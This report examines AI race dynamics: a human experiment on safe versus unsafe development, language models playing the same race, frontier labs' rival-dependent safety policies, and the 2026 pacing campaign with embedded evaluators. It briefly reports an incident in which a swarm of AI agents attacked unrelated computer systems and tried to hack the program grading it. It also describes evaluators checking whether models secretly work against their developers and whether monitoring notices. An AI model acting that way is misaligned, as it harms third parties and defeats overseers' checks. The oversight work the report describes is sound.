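Rival labs hope to be rewarded for getting ahead of each other, an incentive missing from the weak-link and threshold experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) included it in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026. They paired people recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technology race.

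### The rules of the race

In every round, both companies chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds. The company that had gone further by the end won 100 points, or each got 50 if they tied. Unsafe development also earned more points each round. Each company earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.

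At the end of the race, a company that had won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser kept its round earnings and faced no risk of a setback.

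Players saw their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk after every round. They could not talk to each other, and each person played only one race.

### What the payoffs predict

The table shows a player's expected earnings if both players follow one of two simple plans, always Safe or always Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han do not report the belief thresholds in the last column, which are a separate calculation based on the paper's payoffs.

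| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Belief threshold for Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | No belief is enough |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.03 |

Both plans are equilibria when the maximum risk is between about 51.5% and 92.1%. At a maximum risk of 10%, always Unsafe is the better plan whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60%, the game is a stag hunt in which a player should choose Safe only if at least 68% sure that the rival will too. At 90%, a player who is 95% sure that the rival will choose Unsafe should still choose Safe.

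*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the experiment's theoretical predecessor, modeled companies that copy whichever strategies earn the most. When the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way and Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, everyone does better under Safe development if the risk is above 33%. But Unsafe development still takes over unless the risk is above 78%, a threshold that also falls between the experiment's 60% and 90% risk levels.

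### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices in the race, but the results supported neither prediction.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the higher risk reduced Unsafe play by at most about seven percentage points, if at all. To measure attitudes to risk, the experimenters had each person choose one of six gambles before the race. That choice did not significantly predict Unsafe play at either risk level.

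The experimenters added the 10% condition after the first results had come in. Players in that condition chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This was significantly more than in the other two conditions in a simple comparison, but the difference was not significant in regressions that accounted for players' backgrounds. The experimenters ran the three conditions one after another over 13 months, and the mix of players changed. South Africans made up 69% of the sample at 10% risk, 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. Differences between the conditions, or the lack of them, are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the experimenters had assigned players to conditions at random.

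### Why the payoffs predicted so little

The fall in the belief threshold from 0.68 to 0.03 should affect players' choices. If a player thinks there is a 44% chance that the rival will always choose Safe, which is roughly how often people chose it, always choosing Unsafe is better by about 8 points at 60% risk. At 90% risk, always choosing Safe is better by about 20 points.

One reason for the failure is that real players had more than two plans. Someone who is sure that the rival will always choose Safe can choose Unsafe once and Safe from then on, which wins the race by half a step with little risk. At a maximum risk of 90%, this earns about 97 points, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. When such plans are available, always choosing Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Someone who expects the rival to race can choose Safe once and Unsafe afterwards.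 That player finishes half a step behind and loses the prize but escapes the setback, and at 90% earns 16.6 points instead of 6.8.

Adding such plans does not fix the prediction, however. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four plans: the two simple ones, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Players in the model tend to imitate more profitable plans. With strong imitation, the model predicts that players will choose Unsafe 98% of the time at 60% risk and 2% at 90%, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026). The model came close to what people did only when imitation was weak and players often switched plans at random. It fits at those settings because payoffs hardly affect which plans players choose. A player comparing two plans has a 62% chance of switching to one that earns 50 points more, when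 a coin toss would give 50%.

Inexperience may explain more of the result. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, the cost of effort changed behavior only as players gained experience. People in the AI race had one attempt, and the risk built up so gradually that they may never have compared the totals. They also had little financial reason to do so, since each point was worth two pence and the 20-point advantage of playing Safe at 90% risk came to 40 pence.

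Payoffs may therefore be a better guide to what experienced players end up doing than to what people do the first time. Labs can analyze their options far more carefully than someone earning a few pounds online. But unlike these players, labs don't know their payoffs, and they may not get to learn from one race to the next. A fine or a higher estimate of the danger could move labs across a belief threshold without changing what they do for some time.

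### Rivals, laggards and first moves

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. These findings are exploratory, so they are better treated as hypotheses.

The clearest pattern is that people copied their rivals. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The preregistered regression, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, gives a weaker link that narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057). If people do respond this way, one lab's careless or careful release could lead its rivals to do the same.

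The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (*p* = 0.048), but this result is not statistically significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. But the estimates suggest that players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead. This may be because Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to take risks from the start.

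People who chose Unsafe in the first round also chose it somewhat more often later. Their odds of doing so were about a third higher in the simplest regression, but the link weakened once the regression included the rival's behavior and the state of the race. Players chose their own first moves, whereas Al-Ubaydli assigned group histories at random, so the link may only reflect differences between players rather than an effect of the first move. Individual choices remained hard to predict. An algorithm that Pham and colleagues trained on the same data classified people's next move correctly 54% of the time, with Safe and Unsafe moves weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing.

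Players who are behind act differently when catching up is expensive. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people race in pairs to accumulate 16 units of knowledge. Each round, they could invest nothing, a little or a lot, and the loser still had to pay for their investments. In the longer races, on a scale from 0 to 2, players invested an average of 1.65 when level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. Those who started ahead won about 95% of the time, so many players who were behind were right not to spend much.

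In the AI race, Unsafe development cost nothing until the end and was the only way to catch up. For a real lab that has fallen behind, buying more computing power is expensive, but skipping tests saves money. It might therefore spend less than the leader on capabilities but take more risks with what it builds.

Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which competitors could do their research together. Competitors who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who didn't, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the end of the race. Labs that are roughly level may likewise find it easiest to agree on restraint.

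### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same race with language models. Two copies of the same model played each other, and a program prompted each for its next move without revealing the other's choice. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played 30 races, ten at each level of risk. Pham and colleagues call these frontier models, but five of the seven belong to the companies' smaller and cheaper lines.

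The rate of choosing Unsafe varied far more between models than it did for people across the three risk levels. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to people at 54%, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

Each model also played more uniformly than the human players. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group races with similar sequences in the first five rounds, which produced 11 groups. People's races appeared in all 11, while all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A model with the same average as people can therefore be a poor substitute for them in an experiment.

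Some models responded to risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its overall rate of one third implies that it mostly chose Safe at 60% too, even though the belief threshold there is 0.68. A model playing against a copy of itself may have an advantage here, since the copy tends to reason to the same choice. The study did not test models from different companies against each other. The Gemini models also chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, but still chose it more than half the time at 90%. GPT-5-nano barely responded to the risk level.

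Instructions had a larger effect than any of this. In separate runs, Pham and colleagues told models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a lab asked a model how to respond to a rival, the answer might depend more on the prompt's wording than on the game the lab was in.

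It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. It never chose Unsafe at any risk level when the prompt described a technology race, but did so up to about a third of the time when the prompt used other stories with identical rules. The seven models in the main comparison may well have understood more, but Pham and colleagues did not give them the same test.

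### Races with three to five companies

Safe development should be harder to sustain with more companies, as in weak-link games. In the model by Han and colleagues, the risk needed for Safe development to spread rises from 78% with two companies to 94% with five, because one Unsafe company is enough to beat all the Safe ones.

Pham and colleagues ran larger races only with the two small OpenAI models, 180 in all, among three, four or five copies. The table compares what these models did at 90% risk with what the payoffs imply. As before, the thresholds come from a separate calculation that considers only two plans, always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe. The third column shows how sure a player has to be of each rival if the rivals choose independently.

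| Companies | Maximum risk needed for always Safe to be an equilibrium | Belief threshold at 90% risk | Unsafe play by GPT-5-nano at 90% risk | Unsafe play by GPT-5.4-nano at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.5% | 0.03 | 14.5% | 56.7% |
| 3 | 68.5% | 0.40 | 13.3% | 82.4% |
| 4 | 77.7% | 0.69 | 28.8% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 0.85 | 24.2% | 84.7% |

The payoffs imply that group size should matter a lot. With two companies, a player at 90% risk should choose Safe even if it barely trusts its rival, but with five it should do so only if it is at least 85% sure that each of the other four will too. The models' behavior doesn't follow that pattern. From three companies to five, GPT-5-nano's rate of Unsafe play rose and then fell, and GPT-5.4-nano's hardly changed. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe much less often with two companies, but that figure comes from a separate set of runs that the experimenters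 did not design to match the larger races.

Even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies split a fixed market each round, and Safe development has a fixed cost. If all of them choose Safe, each earns 1 point a round with two companies, earns nothing with four, and loses 0.2 points with five. The prompts also got longer with more companies. People have not yet played this race in groups of more than two, so these experiments give no direct evidence of how a third or fourth lab would change human decisions.

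### When the danger is shared

In the experiment, a setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk, which is the largest difference from the situation of real labs. A careless rival could beat a careful player to the prize but could not cause a disaster that harmed both. The experiment therefore leaves out the main reason labs have to care about each other's safety.

If a setback at either company wiped out both companies' earnings, Safe development could become easier or harder to reach. If each Unsafe company added its own independent risk, the belief threshold at 60% would fall from 0.68 to 0.46. If one Unsafe company were enough to create the full risk, as in a weak-link game, the threshold would rise slightly to 0.71. Han and colleagues make this second assumption in a version of their model where disasters also hurt Safe rivals. They find that it makes little difference when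 the final prize dominates, but leads to more Unsafe play when earnings along the way matter more.

The stakes were also small, since players received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more. The players were strangers, and each decided alone within two minutes. In one respect, coordination was easier than in the real race, because players always knew exactly what their rival had just done, but they still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

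## Lab safety policies that depend on what rivals do

People in the AI race experiment tended to copy what their rivals had just done. Several frontier labs have written a similar response into their safety policies, which allow a lab to do less on safety, or require it to do more, depending on how careful its competitors are.

### The promises made at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, during a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, as well as firms from Europe, the Middle East and Asia. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

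The signatories promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models. Total Telecom reported that they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks. That promise made no exception for a lab whose rivals were careless. But each company chose its own threshold for unacceptable risk, so two labs could both keep the promise while accepting very different levels of risk.

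The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before the deadline, and xAI published a draft. About a dozen of the 20 companies that had signed by then met the deadline, and Mistral AI and Zhipu were among those that didn't. A shared deadline and an easily checked task seem to have led some companies to publish even though there was no penalty for failing to, but publishing a document is a far smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

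Nobody had the power to punish a company that missed the deadline or ignored its own framework. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers had already made a voluntary promise to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

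### Permission to do less

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before release, a model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

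The policy has an exception for careless rivals. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and can then lower them only if it:

- judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
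- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim

When the exception appeared, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others. OpenAI has kept the policy. In a separate document on legal compliance published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

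The first of the three conditions protects against some dangers better than others. If each lab's models can cause separate accidents, weaker safeguards at OpenAI always add risk, so the condition should block them. Misuse is closer to a weak-link game, because once a rival offers a model that will help anyone build a weapon, OpenAI could truthfully say that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk.

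Using the exception does harm later, because it leaves the lab that first cut its safeguards with much less reason to restore them. Suppose three labs have safeguards at level 8 on a scale of 10, and one drops to 3. While the other two stay at 8, that lab can raise the group's minimum by five levels by returning to 8. If the other two use the exception and drop to 4, it can raise the minimum by only one level unless they raise theirs too.

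Labs that each try to stay safer than their rival can still weaken their safeguards if they misjudge each other. Suppose two labs start at safety level 8, each underestimates the other's level by two, and each stays one level above its estimate. The first lab believes its rival is at 6 and moves to 7. The second then believes the first is at 5 and moves to 6, and the first responds by moving to 5. Throughout, each believes it is the more careful of the two. This decline can't start if labs underestimate each other by no more than the margin they keep, so the duty to confirm a rival's conduct is important.

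Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the exception. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The three conditions don't apply to this judgment, so a careless rival could influence it without OpenAI announcing any change.

Google DeepMind used looser wording in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A condition like that can apply even if no developer drops its safeguards, because it is enough that others haven't adopted any.

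### Anthropic's change of February 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In an October 2024 revision, it added a footnote with an exception under which it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

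On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, explains that it did so because the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful labs would set the pace. The lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

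Gan's model of three racing labs supports only part of this argument. In it, a lab that slows down alone still reduces the risk of catastrophe, and its rivals slow a little too. But that lab keeps spending on safety. Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make things worse depends on whether a lab that stops training frontier models can still do useful safety research, and on how much its rivals would use that research.

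The decision was still drawing criticism in November 2026, when a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The organizers cited the dropped commitment among their reasons, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

The experiments suggest another objection. Anthropic lowered its commitment because it expected other labs to be careless, not because they had forced it to. Members of Weber's growing groups likewise cut their effort before a newcomer had made a choice, and such expectations can be self-fulfilling. In Anthropic's defense, a promise that a lab would abandon under pressure gives its rivals false assurance. The harm done by the change therefore depends on whether other labs had relied on the promise, and there is little public evidence that they had.

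### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now. An appendix adds commitments that depend on competitors. Two of these can require a delay, but only for "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

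| Anthropic's position when it has, or is about to have, such a model | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make such an argument | Delay as needed until its own safety matches theirs |
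| Competitors are close and at least one may be careless | No promised delay |

A race is most likely in the situation in the last row. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, but rivals can't hold it to that. A third commitment requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar or lower cost, but doesn't necessarily require a delay.

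The first row resembles the leader's choice in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm can wait for its rival to catch up and then race again if the rival doesn't pace. The second row has the weak-link form, because one careless competitor releases Anthropic from the commitment, however careful the others are.

Anthropic mostly promises to strengthen its safeguards if its rivals do, while an exception in OpenAI's policy lets it weaken its safeguards if a rival does. For example, one lab might keep its safeguards at level 5 and promise to raise them to 8 once all its rivals are there, while another starts at 8 but may drop to just above the level of any careless rival. The second lab is safer as long as no rival is careless. If a third lab drops to 3, the second may fall to 4, while the first stays at 5. The first policy limits how far one lab's bad choice can spread, but it may never lead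 to stronger safeguards. The second works well only if no lab is careless.

Anthropic also has rules for arguing that its models add little to a danger that other labs create anyway. Every lab can make this argument at once. If three labs each carry an independent 40% risk of causing a disaster, the total risk is 78%, but each can truthfully say that it adds only 14 percentage points to the risk from the other two. In a pure weak-link game with three careless labs, each could say that it adds nothing. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on this argument, Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, instead of just two executives. It must also publish how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to encourage regulation.

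These commitments are easy to revise. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. It can publish a new version as late as the day that version takes effect, so a rival that relied on the old one might get no warning.

### Three labs whose conditions refer to each other

One lab's unconditional promise to test can lead its rivals to test too. In a simple example, three labs each decide before every major release whether to run a costly safety test. Lab A always tests. Lab B tests if at least one other lab did so last time, and Lab C tests only if both others did. Whatever B and C do at first, all three test from the third release on, because A's testing leads B to test from the second release, and C tests once both of them have.

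Now A changes its policy and tests only if both other labs tested last time. If all three labs are already testing, they continue. But if none is testing, none starts, and all three are still following their policies. By adding a condition, A has created a bad equilibrium.

The change also makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose all three labs have been testing, but C skips two tests in a row and then goes back to its policy. The table shows which labs test in each round.

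| Round | A always tests | A tests only if both others did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (C skips) | A and B | A and B |
| 2 (C skips again) | A and B | B |
| 3 | All three | None |
| 4 and after | All three | None |

If C skipped only one test under A's new policy, A and C would take turns skipping from then on.

A looser condition would help. If A and B each tested as long as at least one other lab did, both could continue even if C never resumed testing. But if all three labs had stopped, this condition wouldn't restart testing, because each lab would be waiting for another to go first.

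Anthropic's original promise resembled A's first policy, though real labs may not follow each other this way. OpenAI's exception depends on the least careful rival, so one reliable lab can't prevent OpenAI from using it. B and C also see exactly what A does, but real labs would have to judge each other from published reports and outside reviews.

### Slowing down without an obligation

Anthropic has slowed down even though it is no longer obliged to pause. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would start training its next models in January at the earliest instead of in November, a delay of six weeks or more. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no safety or security incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic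 wants to use the time to improve alignment and make the models harder to steal.

Neither of the commitments that can require a delay seems to have applied. Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated research, which defines a highly capable model. But Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model probably didn't meet the threshold. Even if a highly capable model was imminent, Anthropic would have needed clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, but its chief executive wrote when announcing the delay that leading American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart".

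People can disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rival trying to predict when Anthropic's commitments will apply faces the same uncertainty.

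The delay is in one way a better signal than a promise, because the lab has to give something up. In Dannenberg and colleagues' threshold experiment, early contributions were better than proposals at predicting what groups would do later. The immediate financial cost may have been small, though. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, so the rise doesn't show clearly how investors saw the delay. Losing ground to rivals would hurt Anthropic more, but that will take longer to show.

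A voluntary delay also gives rivals little to rely on, because they know that Anthropic slowed down once but not what would make it do so again. In the same announcement, Anthropic's chief executive asked Congress to require slower development across the industry.

### What state laws require of every lab

Some safety obligations no longer depend on what rivals do, because state laws impose them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027.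 It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

GovAI notes that the California and New York laws built on company frameworks like Anthropic's. A practice that a few labs began voluntarily is now compulsory for their large competitors. A lab that publishes its framework therefore no longer has to worry that a large rival will save money or avoid embarrassment by keeping its own framework secret.

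The laws leave each company to decide which capabilities count as too dangerous, which safeguards are sufficient and when to pause, and they set no limit on how fast a lab may develop its models. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but OpenAI and Anthropic both handle legal requirements in documents separate from their main safety policies. A lab can therefore put its more demanding promises in a policy it remains free to change.

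The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. In the first stag hunt between the two labs, lowering the belief threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 required a penalty of 6% of what each lab earned when both invested. The penalty in the game also applied to cutting safety itself, whereas a real lab can cut safety and still publish its framework and report incidents on time.

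More disclosure could make conditional promises work better. OpenAI can use its exception only after confirming what a rival has done, and Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor before it promises to match them. Published frameworks and audits could provide some of that evidence. But incident reports go to state officials, not to other labs, and an annual audit is slow for companies only months apart.

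In the three-lab example, the laws would require each lab to publish its testing policy regardless of what the others did. C's policy could still be to test only if A and B do.

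## The 2026 campaign to slow frontier AI together

If each lab will be careful only when its rivals are, they may all have to start at the same time. From June 2026 onward, leaders and employees of the frontier labs said publicly that they wanted something like that. Two labs have since let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but by early December no agreement limited how fast any lab could develop its models.

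### From June to December

In June, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic thought this had not happened yet, but it wanted the world to have the option of slowing down. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Labs would first have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

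The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but promised nothing on behalf of their companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. Reading a message aloud also established common knowledge in the weak-link experiments.

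In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in AI training. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no lab paused. The 2026 statement differed in that many of its signatories worked at the labs, and some led the labs' research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in what Amodei called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, without halting training.

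The plan had three steps. Frontier labs would admit embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rival leaders endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them gave a speed or a date in the passages Berkowitz quotes. Altman's one specific promise was that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too.

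On September 29, President Trump and senior leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Its voluntary steps include internal safety controls, an independent auditor to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the same meeting, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

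Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. Neither the US nor China signed. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk.

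On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a technical paper from one company rather than an agreement between labs.

| Statement | What the signatories took on themselves | Condition | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| June essay | A slowdown or pause by Anthropic | Rivals verifiably do the same | Nothing until rivals act |
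| July statement | Nothing | – | – |
| September essay, step one | Embedded evaluators | None | Who the evaluators are and what they can see |
| September essay, step two | Shared standards and speed limits | Rivals agree and governments help | Nothing until labs agree on a limit |
| White House Accord | Controls, audits and a board committee | None, but voluntary | Whether a company has an auditor and a committee |
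| Paris Call | Shutdown mechanisms, outside tests and incident alerts | Tests only "where appropriate" | Whether tests happened, but not against a common limit |

The Accord was the only one of these texts that leaders of all five large American developers signed. As Gan noted, it doesn't limit speed.

### What embedded evaluators do

Outside evaluators have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A misaligned model can do harm while a lab is still using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. According to Apollo, tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of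 work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

An embedded evaluator works inside the lab, with an office, a badge and a company laptop. Amodei wants evaluators to report incidents, examine how the lab trains its models and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. The arrangement is based on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it has started giving a METR team this kind of access. The team has six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic also works with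 SecureBio and Accenture.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. The work had begun on August 12, a month before Amodei's promise, so the assessment wasn't simply a result of that promise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, and that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

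Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

METR's inside access gave the public information it could not have learned from Anthropic. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read the private version of that report and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

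But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where the redactions mattered but not what they covered, so readers must rely heavily on its judgment.

A rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know how fast Anthropic is moving, but the best evidence would also show the rival how to move faster. This is a serious problem for coordination between labs. An evaluator could avoid it by publishing only whether a lab had stayed within an agreed limit, but the labs would first have to agree on that limit.

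### A narrower version at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, 65 days after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations:

- Apollo Research is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
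- METR is looking for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a second assessment of its monitoring systems should follow.
- Transluce is spending six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire is analyzing what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

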